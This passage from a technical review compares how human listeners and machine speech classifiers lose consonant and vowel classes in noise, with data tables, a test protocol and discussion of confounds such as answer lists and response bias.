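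Toscano and Allen define a token's SNR50 as the signal-to-noise ratio at which listeners make 50% errors. With 16 consonants, that is close to halfway between chance and perfect recall. Of the 896 tokens, 657 crossed 50% errors within the range tested, 18 stayed below 50% even at −22 dB, and 114 stayed above 50% even in quiet. For the remaining 107, the fitted curve gave no usable threshold.

For the 789 tokens with a threshold (SNR50), SNR alone explained 29.0% of the variance in errors. Measuring each token's SNR relative to its own threshold raised this to 62.4%. Part of that rise was guaranteed, because the thresholds were estimated from the same responses they were used to explain. A second analysis used all 896 tokens and added one factor at a time.

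| Factor added | Variance it adds | Total explained |
|---|---|---|
| SNR | 22.8% | 22.8% |
| Consonant | 30.8% | 53.7% |
| Average error of each token | 23.8% | 77.5% |
| Slope of each token's curve | 8.1% | 85.6% |

Differences between tokens of the same consonant therefore mattered about as much as differences between consonants. The share for slopes overstates their importance, because that step adds 880 coefficients to a model of 5,376 data points, and 880 meaningless coefficients would have explained about 4 percentage points by chance. Toscano and Allen attribute the remaining 14% to small differences between listeners and to measurement error, but they analysed averages over listeners, so the regression cannot measure how much listeners differ.

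### How a few weak tokens mislead

Toscano and Allen summarise an earlier study of stops by Singh and Allen, in which 41 of 56 /p/ tokens caused no errors above −10 dB, 11 caused one error each and four caused many. Those four recordings therefore accounted for most of the average error for /p/ at those levels.

In an invented example, ten talkers each record five tokens of /p/ and five of /t/, and each token fails abruptly at its own threshold. All 50 /t/ tokens and 45 of the /p/ tokens fail at −6 dB. The other five /p/ tokens, all from one talker, fail at 12 dB. The level at which recall has fallen by 5 points is therefore 12 dB for /p/ and −6 dB for /t/, an 18 dB gap even though 90% of /p/ tokens fail at the same level as the /t/ tokens.

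At 10 dB, recall is 90% for /p/ and 100% for /t/, but one talker caused the difference. The test therefore shows that this talker's /p/ is fragile, but shows little about /p/ in general. Resampling single tokens gives a 95% interval of 2 to 18 points for the difference, which excludes zero and so makes /p/ seem more fragile. Resampling talkers gives 0 to 30 points, which includes zero because about a third of the resamples leave out that talker.

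The median token SNR50 is −6 dB for both classes, while the mean for /p/ is −4.2 dB. Reporting the median and spread of the token thresholds alongside the class average shows whether the whole class is weak or only a few recordings are. The median alone would hide the weak tokens, which may matter a great deal to a user who speaks like the talkers who produced them. Tokens that fail even in quiet have no meaningful threshold, so the experimenter should count them separately.

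### Confounds and how to check for them

Even a difference that survives these tests may come from the way the experimenter chose or processed the recordings.

| Confound | How it misleads | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Low recall in quiet | A class that starts at 75% looks fragile at every noise level | Report recall in quiet and compare the losses as well |
| Unequal loudness | At a fixed noise level, softer classes have a lower SNR | Repeat the test with all tokens at the same speech level |
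| Unequal duration | Short tokens give the classifier fewer frames to work with | Compare the classes using tokens of similar length |
| SNR set over the whole clip | Short words get less noise than long ones | Recalculate each SNR over the speech alone and see whether the order changes |
| Unequal training counts | The classifier has learned less about rare classes and may avoid their labels | Retrain with equal counts per class |
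| Mislabelled or unclear tokens | Correct answers count as errors | Ask listeners who can't see the labels to identify the tokens in quiet |
| The set of competing classes | A class with a close rival on the list loses recall early | Remove the rival and score the class again |
| Different recording conditions | The classifier may recognise the room or microphone instead of the word | Train a classifier on the silent parts of the clips |

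Which of two classes is more fragile can depend on the list of possible answers. In Miller and Nicely's data, listeners choosing among 16 consonants at −12 dB SNR recognised /k/ slightly more often than /b/, 26% against 23%. When they chose among only the six stops at the same SNR, they recognised 68% of /b/ but 40% of /k/. The shorter list removed /v/ and /dh/, the sounds most often confused with /b/, but kept /p/ and /t/, the sounds most often confused with /k/. A claim that /b/ is fragile is therefore incomplete without the list. With a classifier, the experimenter can often test the effect of removing a class without retraining, by ignoring its score and taking the highest of the rest.

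Toscano and Allen suggest finding bad labels by looking for tokens with many errors but low entropy, which means that listeners agree on an answer other than the label. When a token is unclear, listeners give scattered answers instead. Phatak and Allen removed unclear utterances before comparing consonants. Experimenters should use listeners' answers in quiet to decide which tokens to remove, since removing the ones the classifier gets wrong would make every class look better than it is.

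The check on silent parts comes from Ferrer and colleagues. They describe it for medical speech data, where patients and healthy speakers were often recorded in different rooms. If a classifier trained only on the silences does better than chance, the background differs between the classes. Added noise may then lower recall by masking the background rather than the speech.

### A complete test protocol

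The protocol below is for a ten-class classifier. Its budget is meant to be large enough to detect a 10-point difference, 60% against 70%, between two classes named in advance.

1. **State the claim.** Write down the pair of classes, the type of noise, the smallest difference that matters and whether the claim concerns one trained classifier or a training method.
2. **Choose the tokens.** Take 220 talkers who are not in the training data, with two tokens of each class from each talker. That gives 440 tokens per class and 4,400 in all. With a correlation of 0.2 within talkers, 440 tokens are worth 367 independent ones, just above the required 356.
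3. **Check the labels.** Have at least two listeners identify every token in quiet. Remove the unclear ones before running the classifier, and record how many each class loses.
4. **Set the levels.** Calculate the SNR over the speech only. Use a small set of other recordings to find the range in which recall falls from its value in quiet to near chance. Seven levels from −5 to 25 dB, 5 dB apart, would suit many classifiers.
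5. **Add the noise.** Give each token five stretches of noise that the classifier did not train on, and use the same five at every level. Different tokens should get different stretches, so that one unusual stretch doesn't affect a whole class.
6. **Run the classifier.** The noisy versions number 4,400 × 7 × 5 = 154,000, and the quiet ones bring the total to 158,400. At 500 clips per second, this takes about five minutes. Save the talker, token, class, level, noise stretch, answer and raw scores each time.
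7. **Calculate the results.** For each class, find the recall at every level, the SNR50, the most common error and how often the classifier gives that label to other classes, which reveals response bias. For each token, find its own SNR50.
8. **Resample by talker.** Use at least 10,000 resamples to get intervals for the recalls, thresholds and differences. Also count how often each class comes out as the most fragile. If the same class comes last in only 40% of resamples, the test hasn't identified the most fragile class.
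9. **Correct for multiple comparisons.** The pair named in step 1 needs no correction. For a search through all 45 pairs, use Holm's method, with which this budget detects differences of about 14 points.
10. **Check the confounds.** Work through the table above. For a claim about a training method, repeat steps 6 to 9 with at least five separately trained copies.
11. **Report the table.** Give one row per class, with the list of possible answers and the SNR convention in the caption.

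A test of time-stretch or frequency warping needs no noise draws, so seven factors plus the reference at factor 1 require only 35,200 classifications.

Two rows of the final table might look like this, with invented values and 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens kept, of 440 | 436 | 438 |
| Recall in quiet | 97% | 98% |
| Recall at 5 dB | 62% (57–67) | 81% (77–85) |
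| Class SNR50 | 3.3 dB (2.4 to 4.2) | −1.0 dB (−1.9 to −0.1) |
| Median token SNR50 | 3.0 dB | −1.4 dB |
| Middle half of token SNR50s | −1 to 7 dB | −5 to 3 dB |
| Tokens wrong in quiet | 13 | 9 |
| Most common error at 5 dB | Class C | Class A |

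## Which speech sounds do human listeners lose first?

Listeners lose /f/, /th/, /v/, /dh/ and /b/ early in both white and speech-shaped noise. The order in which they lose the other consonants depends on the type of noise. For example, /m/ is among the first lost in speech-shaped noise and among the last in white noise. Listeners also miss /m/ far more often at the end of a syllable than at the start.

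### Speech-shaped noise

Phatak and Allen (2007), in *Consonant and vowel confusions in speech-weighted noise*, combined 16 consonants with the vowels of "father", "bet", "bit" and "bat". They played the 64 syllables in quiet and at SNRs from −22 to −2 dB, the same design as in Toscano and Allen's study. They kept the ten best of the 14 native English speakers who finished the test. They then removed 146 of the 896 recordings because those ten listeners misheard them more than 20% of the time in quiet.

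The consonants fell into three groups. Recall for /t/, /s/, /z/, /sh/ and /zh/ was above 50% even at −22 dB. Below −20 dB, recall for /f/, /th/, /v/, /dh/, /b/ and /m/ approached the 6% expected from guessing. The remaining five, /n/, /p/, /g/, /k/ and /d/, did almost as well as /s/ and /t/ above −10 dB but fell steeply below that. The gap between consonants was widest at −20 dB, where listeners identified almost 80% of /z/ sounds but only 6% of /v/ sounds.

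The spectra of the speech and the noise explain why /s/ and /t/ did so well. Above 1,000 Hz, the noise fell by 9 dB per octave. The speech fell at a similar rate up to 1,500 Hz, but by only about 3 dB per octave above that. At an overall SNR of 0 dB, the average speech was therefore stronger than the noise above 2,000 Hz, and more than 10 dB stronger above 6,000 Hz. The hiss of an /s/ and the burst of a /t/ have much of their energy at these frequencies.

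The noise therefore didn't match the speech exactly, and this mismatch could have created the groups. But Phatak and Allen found the same three groups in data from Grant and Walden (1996), who used noise that matched the speech more closely. Grant and Walden's listeners needed an SNR about 8 dB higher to identify half the consonants.

### White noise

*Consonant confusions in white noise* (Phatak, Lovitt and Allen, 2008) describes a 2005 repetition of Miller and Nicely's experiment. The repetition used recorded syllables, 18 talkers and 24 listeners, one of whom was excluded. The recalls in this table come from the paper's published counts. The last column gives each consonant's group in speech-shaped noise.

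| Consonant | Recall at 0 dB | Recall at −6 dB | Most common error at −6 dB | Recall in speech-shaped noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| /n/ | 98% | 91% | /m/ | Middle |
| /m/ | 96% | 86% | /n/ | Low |
| /zh/ | 95% | 73% | /g/ | High |
| /z/ | 91% | 75% | /zh/ | High |
| /d/ | 88% | 61% | /g/ | Middle |
| /p/ | 85% | 60% | /k/ | Middle |
| /g/ | 84% | 52% | /d/ | Middle |
| /sh/ | 82% | 59% | /zh/ | High |
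| /s/ | 81% | 71% | /z/ | High |
| /k/ | 80% | 54% | /p/ | Middle |
| /t/ | 77% | 45% | /p/ | High |
| /v/ | 69% | 58% | /b/ | Low |
| /f/ | 59% | 37% | /b/ | Low |
| /b/ | 54% | 42% | /v/ | Low |
| /dh/ | 43% | 23% | /v/ | Low |
| /th/ | 35% | 26% | /dh/ | Low |

The ranking also changes with the noise level. Between 0 and −6 dB, /t/ lost roughly 30 points and /v/ only about 10, so /v/ overtook /t/.

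The weakest consonants are probably even weaker than they appear in the table. Phatak and colleagues removed 32 of their 286 recordings because listeners often misheard them in quiet. Judging from the number of responses left, these included about two-thirds of the /dh/ recordings and half of the /th/ recordings, but none of /m/ or /n/.

The sound /m/ changes places because the two noises have most of their power at different frequencies. About 65% of the power of the speech-shaped noise lies below 1,000 Hz and 8% above 2,000 Hz. For the white noise, which covered 200 to 6,500 Hz, the figures are 13% and 71%. White noise therefore masks the high-frequency energy of /s/ and /t/ much more effectively, but it has little power at low frequencies, where most of the energy of /m/ is.

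/m/ ranked higher in white noise than in speech-shaped noise because other consonants became harder to hear by a larger margin, not because /m/ became easier to hear at the same stated SNR. Of the 192 recordings used in both experiments, 174 needed a higher SNR in white noise to reach 90% recall. The average difference between the experiments was 10 to 12 dB, though part of it probably arose because the 2005 experiment set the SNR by the peak level of the speech instead of its rms. The change to white noise most affected the consonants that did best in speech-shaped noise, and least affected /m/, /n/ and /v/.

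Phatak and Allen concluded in 2007 that white noise affects consonants more evenly than speech-shaped noise does. They based this on Miller and Nicely's data, where the widest range of recall across consonants was 50% to 90%. The repetition of Miller and Nicely's experiment gives this conclusion little support, because recall at −6 dB ranged from 23% to 91%, nearly as wide a range as the 6% to 80% in speech-shaped noise.

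### What the articulation index predicts

Because the articulation index works band by band, it can allow for differences between noise spectra. Phatak and Allen calculate it as

AI = (1/20) Σ min[(1/3) log10(1 + r²s²), 1]

where the sum runs over 20 bands, s is the rms amplitude of the speech in a band divided by that of the noise, and r is the ratio of the speech's peaks to its rms amplitude. A band contributes almost nothing if the speech peaks are far below the noise, half its maximum if they are 15 dB above it, and the full amount from 30 dB. With 16 consonants, Allen's formula turns the index into an error rate of (15/16) · e^AI, where e is roughly the error rate left at an index of 1.

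The index predicts average accuracy well across different noises. The SNR at which listeners reached 50% correct differed by about 13 dB across the experiments of Phatak and Allen, Grant and Walden, and Miller and Nicely, but the three accuracy curves nearly coincide when plotted against the index. Miller and Nicely's curve fits least well, perhaps because their recordings no longer exist, so the index had to be estimated from typical speech.

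The formula also fits most single consonants, 12 of 16 in speech-shaped noise and 13 of 16 in white noise, but only if each has its own value of e. So it can't predict which consonant fails first without listening data for each one. Phatak and Allen estimate e at about 0.01 for the consonants with low recall in speech-shaped noise, 0.00003 for the middle group and 0.00002 for the high group. At an index of 0.3, these values give error rates of 24% for the low group and 4% for each of the other two. The estimates are rough, since these error rates average about 10%, while the single curve fitted to all consonants gives 16%.

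These values suggest that listeners often mishear /f/, /th/, /v/, /dh/ and /b/ in both kinds of noise partly because these consonants seem to be harder to tell apart even when they are as audible as others. For example, allowing for audibility removes most of the difference between /s/ and /d/, but listeners still recognise /f/ much less well than either. Most of the recordings that listeners misheard in quiet also contained these five consonants, and Phatak and Allen suggest that they are hard to pronounce clearly. /m/ is the exception in the low group, because its e is not unusually high and its poor recall in speech-shaped noise comes mainly from masking.

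Another possible explanation is that Phatak and Allen calculated the spectra from whole syllables, in which the vowel dominates the low frequencies. A weakness of /f/ or /b/ in that range would not show up in the spectra, so the index could not correct for it.

The vowel after a consonant also affects how listeners mishear the consonant. In speech-shaped noise, they mainly mistook /f/ for /th/ before the vowels of "bit" and "bat", but before the vowel of "father", /th/ was only one of several common errors. Results from a single vowel, such as those in the table above, may therefore not hold for others.

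### Losing a single cue

Listeners can also miss a consonant when noise covers one small region of time and frequency, even if the rest of the syllable is audible. Régnier and Allen looked for this region in /t/ in *A method to identify noise-robust perceptual features* (2008). For recordings from both experiments, they calculated how far the speech rose above the noise at each moment and frequency, and compared this with the SNR at which listeners began to mishear the consonant.

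The important region was the burst, where energy between about 2,000 and 8,000 Hz starts almost simultaneously. In one recording, noise covered the burst at about −2 dB, and recall began to fall at the same level. In another recording, which had a stronger burst, both happened at about −15 dB.

The type of noise determines when the burst disappears. Listeners identified one /ta/ reliably down to −16 dB in speech-shaped noise but only down to 0 dB in white noise. In stronger white noise, they mostly heard /p/ or /k/, while in speech-shaped noise the only common error was /d/. This helps explain why /p/, /t/ and /k/ form a group of confusable sounds in white noise but not in speech-shaped noise.

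For most /t/ recordings, the burst became inaudible at close to the level where recall fell to 90%. This somewhat overstates the agreement, because Régnier and Allen chose the bandwidth and the audibility threshold separately for each noise to best fit the same listening results.

They then tested the burst more directly by cutting ten recordings of /ta/ from the start in 5 ms steps. Ten listeners heard the shortened syllables at 0 and 12 dB in speech-shaped noise. For nine recordings, listeners stopped hearing /t/ by the time about 30 ms was gone, and mostly heard /p/ instead. Recall of /t/ typically fell from over 90% to under 10% with just 5 to 10 ms of further cutting. In the tenth recording, strong high-frequency energy continued after the initial burst, and some listeners went on hearing /t/.

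This is good evidence that the start of the consonant distinguishes /t/ from /p/. It does not show that the part above 2,000 Hz is responsible, because cutting the recording removes all frequencies at once. Régnier and Allen propose removing only the high frequencies as the next test.

The 2005 counts also show that, at −6 dB, listeners heard /t/ as /p/ 24% of the time but /p/ as /t/ only 10% of the time. We would expect this imbalance if noise hides the burst of a /t/ but rarely adds one to a /p/. A preference for answering /p/ over /t/ could also produce it, but the cutting experiment makes the lost burst a more likely cause.

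### Where the repetition disagreed with the original

Average accuracy in the 2005 experiment was close to Miller and Nicely's, and so were most confusions among stops and nasals. The results differed most on voicing in fricatives. Miller and Nicely's listeners rarely confused voiced fricatives with voiceless ones, but the later listeners often did, mostly by hearing a voiceless sound as voiced. At −6 dB, they heard /sh/ as /zh/ 22% of the time and /s/ as /z/ 13% of the time, but made each reverse error only 3% of the time.

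Phatak and Allen had found the same bias in speech-shaped noise and suggested that the noise's low-frequency energy might sound like voicing. That explanation is unlikely because the bias also appears in white noise. Grant and Walden's data show it too, so the recordings and computer procedure are probably not the cause either. Phatak and colleagues suggest that the 1955 listeners made fewer voicing errors because they had taken turns as talkers and knew each other's voices.

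The direction of the bias may come from the sounds themselves. When the experimenters cut the start off an /s/, listeners first heard it as /z/, but they never heard a shortened /z/ as /s/. An /s/ may therefore contain the cues for /z/ plus something extra, which noise can hide. Compressing an /s/ in time might also make it sound more like /z/, although none of these experiments tested that.

The figures for /th/ and /dh/ are harder to interpret. Even in quiet, listeners heard 9% of /th/ sounds as /dh/ and 12% of /dh/ sounds as /th/. English spells both sounds "th", so some listeners may have heard the right consonant and clicked the wrong button.

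The results also differed in smaller ways on place of articulation. Miller and Nicely's listeners confused /p/ and /k/ with each other more than with /t/, while the 2005 listeners confused all three about equally. The 2005 listeners also heard /f/ as /b/ 17% of the time at −6 dB, and some heard /v/ as /m/. Neither confusion stands out in the 1955 data. Anyone who uses the 1955 matrices as the only human reference may therefore mistake some common human errors, such as hearing /sh/ as /zh/, for errors that only a machine makes.

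### Vowels

Phatak and Allen's four vowels were about equally robust, though the vowel in "bit" was slightly more robust than the others. At −22 dB, listeners identified each vowel more than 30% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In strong speech-shaped noise, listeners recognised /s/, /z/, /sh/, /zh/ and /t/ more often than the vowels, which contradicts the common assumption that vowels are always easier to recognise in noise than consonants.

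Most vowel errors at milder levels stayed within two pairs, the long vowels of "father" and "bat" and the short vowels of "bet" and "bit". An analysis of the confusions suggested that duration was the most important cue for telling the two pairs apart. If listeners depend more on duration as noise hides the formants, stretching a vowel may cause more errors in noise than in quiet. The evidence for this is weak, though, because it comes from only four vowels.

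Benkí (2003), in *Analysis of English Nonsense Syllable Recognition in Noise*, tested more vowels using 120 nonsense syllables, each with a consonant at both ends. He recorded them all himself, and 37 listeners typed what they heard at SNRs from −14 to −5 dB. The noise level followed the speech level, so weak sounds got less noise than they would in a room.

Noise obscured the height of the tongue less than its position towards the front or back of the mouth. As the SNR rose from −14 to −5 dB, the share of information transmitted about height rose from about 60% to 80%, and the share about front or back position from just under 20% to 70%. Height depends mainly on the lowest formant, which is usually the strongest, while front or back position depends mainly on the weaker second formant.

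Listeners also made some vowel errors more often in one direction than the other. At −14 dB, they heard the vowel of "boot" as that of "beet" 45% of the time, but made the reverse error 14% of the time. They heard the vowel of "boat" as that of "bait" 34% of the time and made the reverse error 9% of the time. Benkí suggests that neighbouring consonants shift vowels made at the back of the mouth towards the front, and that noise makes it harder for listeners to allow for this.

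### The beginning and end of a syllable

Listeners generally recognise consonants better at the start of a syllable than at the end. In Benkí's experiment, the share of information transmitted was about 15 percentage points higher for initial consonants than for final ones. The table gives recall at −14 dB for the seven consonants he tested in both positions.

| Consonant | Initial | Final |
|---|---|---|
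| /s/ | 92% | 48% |
| /p/ | 67% | 44% |
| /k/ | 65% | 25% |
| /l/ | 65% | 49% |
| /d/ | 61% | 33% |
| /t/ | 45% | 45% |
| /m/ | 40% | 3% |

Each figure comes from 11 listeners and 12 or 13 syllables spoken by one talker, so small differences between consonants mean little, but the fall for /m/ is far too large to dismiss. Over the three lowest SNRs, listeners reported no final consonant for 35% of /m/ endings and 27% of /n/ endings, compared with only 1% to 3% of /p/, /t/, /k/ and /s/ endings.

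Benkí attributes this partly to how people produce nasals. At the start of a syllable, the talker closes the mouth and opens the passage to the nose at the same time, which makes the change from nasal to vowel abrupt. At the end of a syllable, the passage opens during the vowel, so the vowel blends into the nasal. The auditory nerve also responds especially strongly to sudden rises in energy, which helps listeners hear initial consonants in general.

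Initial /m/ did poorly here too, although it was one of the two most robust consonants in the white-noise experiments. This is probably partly because listeners had more answers to choose from. Miller and Nicely's 16 consonants include only one that sounds much like /m/, which is /n/. Benkí's listeners could answer with any English sound, and at −14 dB they heard initial /m/ as /l/ 23% of the time and as /n/ 13% of the time. The noise and the talker also differed, so the choice of answers may not explain the whole gap. Still, the high recall of nasals in white noise comes from tests that left out /l/, /r/ and /w/, and it may not hold for a vocabulary that includes them.

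## Which classes do machine classifiers lose first?

In noise, machine classifiers seem to lose place of articulation early and nasals late, much as listeners do in white noise. But they start to fail at noise levels that listeners handle easily, and in strong noise some label almost every sound /s/. The order in which they lose the other classes is uncertain, because few studies publish results for each class at several noise levels. Many of the detailed error analyses used clean speech, so they show which classes are hard to recognize, but not which ones classifiers lose first as noise increases.

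### Miller and Nicely's test with two speech models

The closest machine counterpart to Miller and Nicely's experiment is a test of wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM that Rodriguez, Attia and Espy-Wilson presented at a conference in May 2026. According to the abstract, published by UMD Linguistics, the models lagged 12 dB behind listeners, so the noise had to be about 16 times weaker in power for the models to match the listeners.

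If the lag is the same at every level, the models got about 27% correct at 0 dB, which Miller and Nicely's listeners scored at −12 dB. At 0 dB, the listeners got 72%. Part of the lag could come from the noise level, if the experimenters didn't set it by the vowel's peak level as Miller and Nicely did. The models were also trained on running speech, so isolated syllables differ from their training data.

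The models recognised nasals more accurately than other sounds across the SNRs. But Miller and Nicely's white noise and consonant list both give nasals an advantage. If the new test used the same noise and consonants, its result may not hold in speech-shaped noise, where listeners lose /m/ early.

When the models misclassified a voiceless stop, they mostly got the place of articulation wrong but the voicing right, as listeners do. The abstract doesn't report recall for individual consonants, so it doesn't show whether the models, like listeners, also lose /f/, /th/, /v/, /dh/ and /b/ early.

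### Earlier measurements of the gap

*Effect of speech-intrinsic variations on human and automatic recognition of spoken phonemes* (2011) reports a 15 dB gap between listeners and a recogniser of that time. To find out where the recogniser lost information, the experimenters turned its features back into sound and played it to listeners, who needed an SNR about 10 dB higher than for the original speech. The features therefore accounted for about 10 of the 15 dB, before the classifier made any decision. That share may be slightly too high, because the rebuilt speech probably also sounds unnatural.

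At low SNRs, the listeners also used timing better than the machine did. Classes that differ mainly in duration, such as long and short vowels, are therefore likely candidates for early failure in such a machine. The 2011 and 2026 studies used different test material and different listeners, so the fall from 15 dB to 12 dB doesn't measure progress.

*The Interspeech 2008 Consonant Challenge* (Cooke and Scharenborg, 2008) describes a shared test of 24 consonants, each between two vowels, in quiet and in six kinds of noise. Listeners identified 93.8% of the consonants in quiet and between 67% and 80% in the noises. Two baseline recognisers scored 88.5% and 84.4%, but these scores are for clean speech only, so they don't measure how fragile the recognisers are.

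Even in clean speech, the machines and the listeners had different weak points. The better recogniser, which used MFCCs, transmitted more information about voicing than the listeners did but much less about place of articulation. Its accuracy fell furthest below theirs on nasals and on stops other than /b/ and /p/. Results for individual consonants are rough, because each had only 16 test tokens and a single error changes recall by about 6 percentage points.

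The machine's advantage on voicing is probably smaller than it looks. Most of the listeners' voicing errors in quiet were among /f/, /v/, /th/ and /dh/, and some listeners may have heard the right sound but chosen the wrong symbol. Cooke and Scharenborg also cite several earlier comparisons in which much of the listeners' lead came from perceiving voicing better.

The noise level can also change which of two networks makes fewer errors. *Self-Supervised Models for Phoneme Recognition* (2025) compares two networks on recordings of children with classroom noise, grouped by signal-to-noise ratio. On sentences, the network built on WavLM made more errors than the other above 25 dB (12.5% against 10.6%) but fewer below 10 dB (26.8% against 30.0%). These are overall error rates, which could hide a similar reversal between classes.

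### Noise mistaken for a fricative

In very strong noise, listeners guess or give up, but a classifier must still output one of its labels. The class it outputs most often can then appear to be the most robust.

*Evaluating Automatic Speech Recognition Systems in Comparison With Human Perception Results* tests two recognisers on consonants between two "ah" vowels, in white noise at SNRs from 40 to −20 dB. One was a hidden Markov model, an older statistical system, and the other was a neural network with five hidden layers. The older system labelled most consonants /s/ at around 0 dB and below, and the neural network did the same at the lowest SNRs. Human listeners heard six of the syllables and gave no answer at −20 dB.

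Both recognisers answer mostly /s/ in white noise, so recall alone would make /s/ seem the last class to fail. Using d', which also accounts for false alarms, would reveal this bias. The bias has two likely causes. White noise resembles the hiss of an /s/, and /s/ is the most common consonant in the training part of TIMIT, the corpus on which both recognisers learned, so they may prefer it when the evidence is poor. Repeating the test with low-frequency noise would help separate the two causes. If the answers were still mostly /s/, the preference would come from the training data.

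The same paper reports that the neural network made the most errors in place, then manner, then voicing, the same order as the listeners. This match is weak evidence that the network and the listeners lose features in the same way, because random answers would also produce the most errors in place. With the paper's grouping of 24 consonants, they would get place wrong about 78% of the time and voicing only about 41%. The confusion matrices are more informative. At −12 dB, Miller and Nicely's listeners mostly confused voiced consonants with other voiced consonants and voiceless with other voiceless ones, but neither recogniser showed this pattern. The wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM results suggest that newer models preserve voicing, at least for voiceless stops.

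Background noise caused similar errors in a system for recognising letters over the telephone. *English Alphabet Recognition with Telephone Speech* reports that the system often classified noise as the consonants of "F" and "S" or of "M" and "N". The system's designers added an extra "letter" so that it could classify these sounds as noise instead.

Gessinger, Shams and Carson-Berndsen (2025), in *Under the Hood*, studied the effect more closely in wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper. They used 30 words and 30 invented words spoken by one woman, and altered a single /m/, /n/, /r/ or /l/ near the end of each. One version added noise to the sound at 0 dB, another replaced the sound with noise, and two others replaced it with silence. They then used small classifiers to predict the sound's place, manner and voicing from the models' internal values.

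Replacing the sound with noise did the most damage, and adding noise did the least. In the layers where the small classifiers worked best, fricatives made up 74% of wav2vec 2.0's errors and 56% of Whisper's when noise replaced the sound. When silence replaced it, the most common errors were stops, which begin with silence.

When noise replaces a speech sound, people often hear the word as complete, with a noise on top of it, but a silent gap breaks the illusion. Both models showed the opposite pattern, preserving the missing sound's properties better across a silent gap than across a noisy one. They seem to process the noise as part of the word rather than as something covering it.

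Of the four sounds, both models preserved /n/ best. The odds of finding the correct place were about eight times as high for /n/ as for /m/ in wav2vec 2.0, and about twice as high in Whisper. But /n/ stood out even when noise or silence had replaced it, so its acoustic properties can't fully explain the advantage. Gessinger and colleagues note that /n/ is the most common consonant in conversational English and the second most common in TIMIT, on which they trained the small classifiers. The advantage may therefore be a bias towards a frequent answer, and part of it may come from the small classifiers rather than the speech models.

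### What errors in clean speech can show

Errors in clean speech show which classes have small margins before any distortion is added. *Phonetic Error Analysis of Raw Waveform Acoustic Models* (Loweimi, Yue and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the errors of networks that take raw audio samples as input. The paper's best network trained only on TIMIT had a phone error rate of 15.3%, which includes wrong, missing and extra sounds in whole sentences.

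The networks mainly confused stops with fricatives, and vowels with diphthongs and semivowels. Systems using mel-like features made similar errors, and Loweimi and colleagues conclude that the confusions come from similarities between the sounds, not from the input representation. The corpus may also be a cause, because all the systems learned from TIMIT's labels, and any ambiguous labels would lead to similar errors across them.

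When the networks replaced a voiceless sound, the replacement was voiceless only 46% of the time. That is more than the 18% expected if they chose among the other 38 labels at random, but much less than in Miller and Nicely's test, where 89% of responses to /p/ at −12 dB were voiceless. Voicing is often unclear in running speech, for example at the end of a word, so voicing errors in sentences don't mean a classifier will lose voicing first in isolated syllables.

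Which classes were weakest also depended on the network and its training data. Adding layers that follow the sound over time cut errors by an average of 28% for diphthongs, 19% for fricatives and 18% for semivowels, but only about 10% for vowels. Training first on a second corpus of clean speech cut errors by about 30% for consonants and 10% for vowels. Loweimi and colleagues suggest that vowels gained less because they vary a lot between speakers and the second corpus had only 284 speakers, compared with 630 in TIMIT.

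These errors would help predict which sounds a classifier loses first if noise simply made existing confusions more frequent. Steinhardt, Keshishian and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSpeech models show Human-like Performance and Processing of Cochlear Implant Inputs*, report this pattern in a network that turns sentences into phonemes. The network often confused /k/ with /t/, /p/ with /t/ and /m/ with /n/, and stronger distortion amplified the confusions it already made. It also answered /t/, /s/ and the vowel of "cut" more often than listeners do.

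The two recognisers that labelled almost every sound /s/ are a counterexample, since their errors in clean speech would not predict that failure. The network of Steinhardt and colleagues may have behaved differently because it was trained on mildly distorted speech as well as clean speech. A clean-speech confusion matrix therefore shows which classes to watch, but it can't replace a test at several noise levels.

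### Sentences give machines more help

Machines do much better relative to listeners when the test uses sentences. *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines* (Patman and Chodroff, 2024) compared native British English listeners with versions of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper in speech-shaped noise and pub noise. According to UZH News' *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, Whisper large-v3 beat the listeners in every condition except pub noise, where the two were about equal. Listeners did better than wav2vec 2.0.

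This is consistent with the 12 dB lag on isolated consonants, because Whisper large-v3 wasn't in that test and wav2vec 2.0 lost to listeners in both. Part of the difference between the two comparisons therefore comes from the model. Whisper was trained on more than 4 million hours of speech, and wav2vec 2.0 on 960 hours. Testing Whisper and listeners on the same consonants, both in isolation and in sentences, would show how much of Whisper's lead depends on context.

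Context probably still helped, although the experimenters chose sentences in which the next word was hard to predict from the preceding ones. Even in such sentences, grammar and vocabulary rule out many sequences of sounds. The errors also suggest that Whisper relies on these constraints. In the hardest conditions, wav2vec 2.0 often produced gibberish, while Whisper tended to produce complete, grammatical sentences with the wrong content. Listeners more often wrote fragments.

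A correct word in a transcript is therefore poor evidence that the model recognised each sound in it. *PEDBench* (Shi, Rackauckas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 speech models detect when a speaker says the wrong sound, without adding noise. On sentences read by non-native speakers, Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash accepted 72% of the mispronounced sounds as the expected ones and rejected 5% of the correct sounds. MultiIPA, a phoneme recogniser based on wav2vec 2.0, accepted only 16% of the mispronounced sounds but rejected 49% of the correct ones.

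In a stability test, the first model might keep transcribing a word correctly after the distortion had turned one of its consonants into another, and the second might change its answer when the sound had barely changed. Neither behaviour reliably shows which sounds are lost first. The figures are also somewhat uncertain because it isn't always clear what the speakers said. Human annotators who relabelled 100 of the recordings missed 49% of the errors in the original labels.

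### Spoken letters

How easily a classifier loses a whole word depends largely on how similar the closest-sounding word is. The English letters "B", "C", "D", "E", "G", "P", "T", "V" and "Z" (pronounced "zee") all end in the same vowel, so a classifier must tell them apart by a short consonant, or by its absence in "E". In *Speaker-independent English alphabet recognition*, Fanty and Cole (1990) call these nine letters a very difficult subset. They built a separate classifier for the nine and used it whenever the main system's first answer was one of them. Features chosen for this subset cut its error rate by 20% compared with features designed for the whole alphabet.

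Cole and Fanty, in *Spoken Letter Recognition*, list the letter pairs that require the finest distinctions, including "B" and "D", "B" and "P", "D" and "T", "V" and "Z", and "M" and "N". The consonant in "M" and "N" comes at the end, where listeners in Benkí's experiment recognised almost no /m/. Another paper with the same title reports 96% accuracy on isolated letters. If all 26 letters were equally common in that test and every error fell on the nine similar ones, the error rate on those nine would have been about 12%. A classifier with 96% overall accuracy can therefore be much less accurate on one group of letters, even without noise.

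Miller and Nicely's matrix for the six stops at −12 dB shows how much a single competing sound can matter. The next table uses their counts for /p/, /t/, /b/ and /d/, the consonants in the names of four of these letters, and includes only the answers that appear on each list.

| Consonant | Recall with /p/, /t/, /b/ and /d/ as answers | Recall with /t/, /b/ and /d/ as answers |
|---|---|---|
| /p/ | 59% | |
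| /t/ | 54% | 89% |
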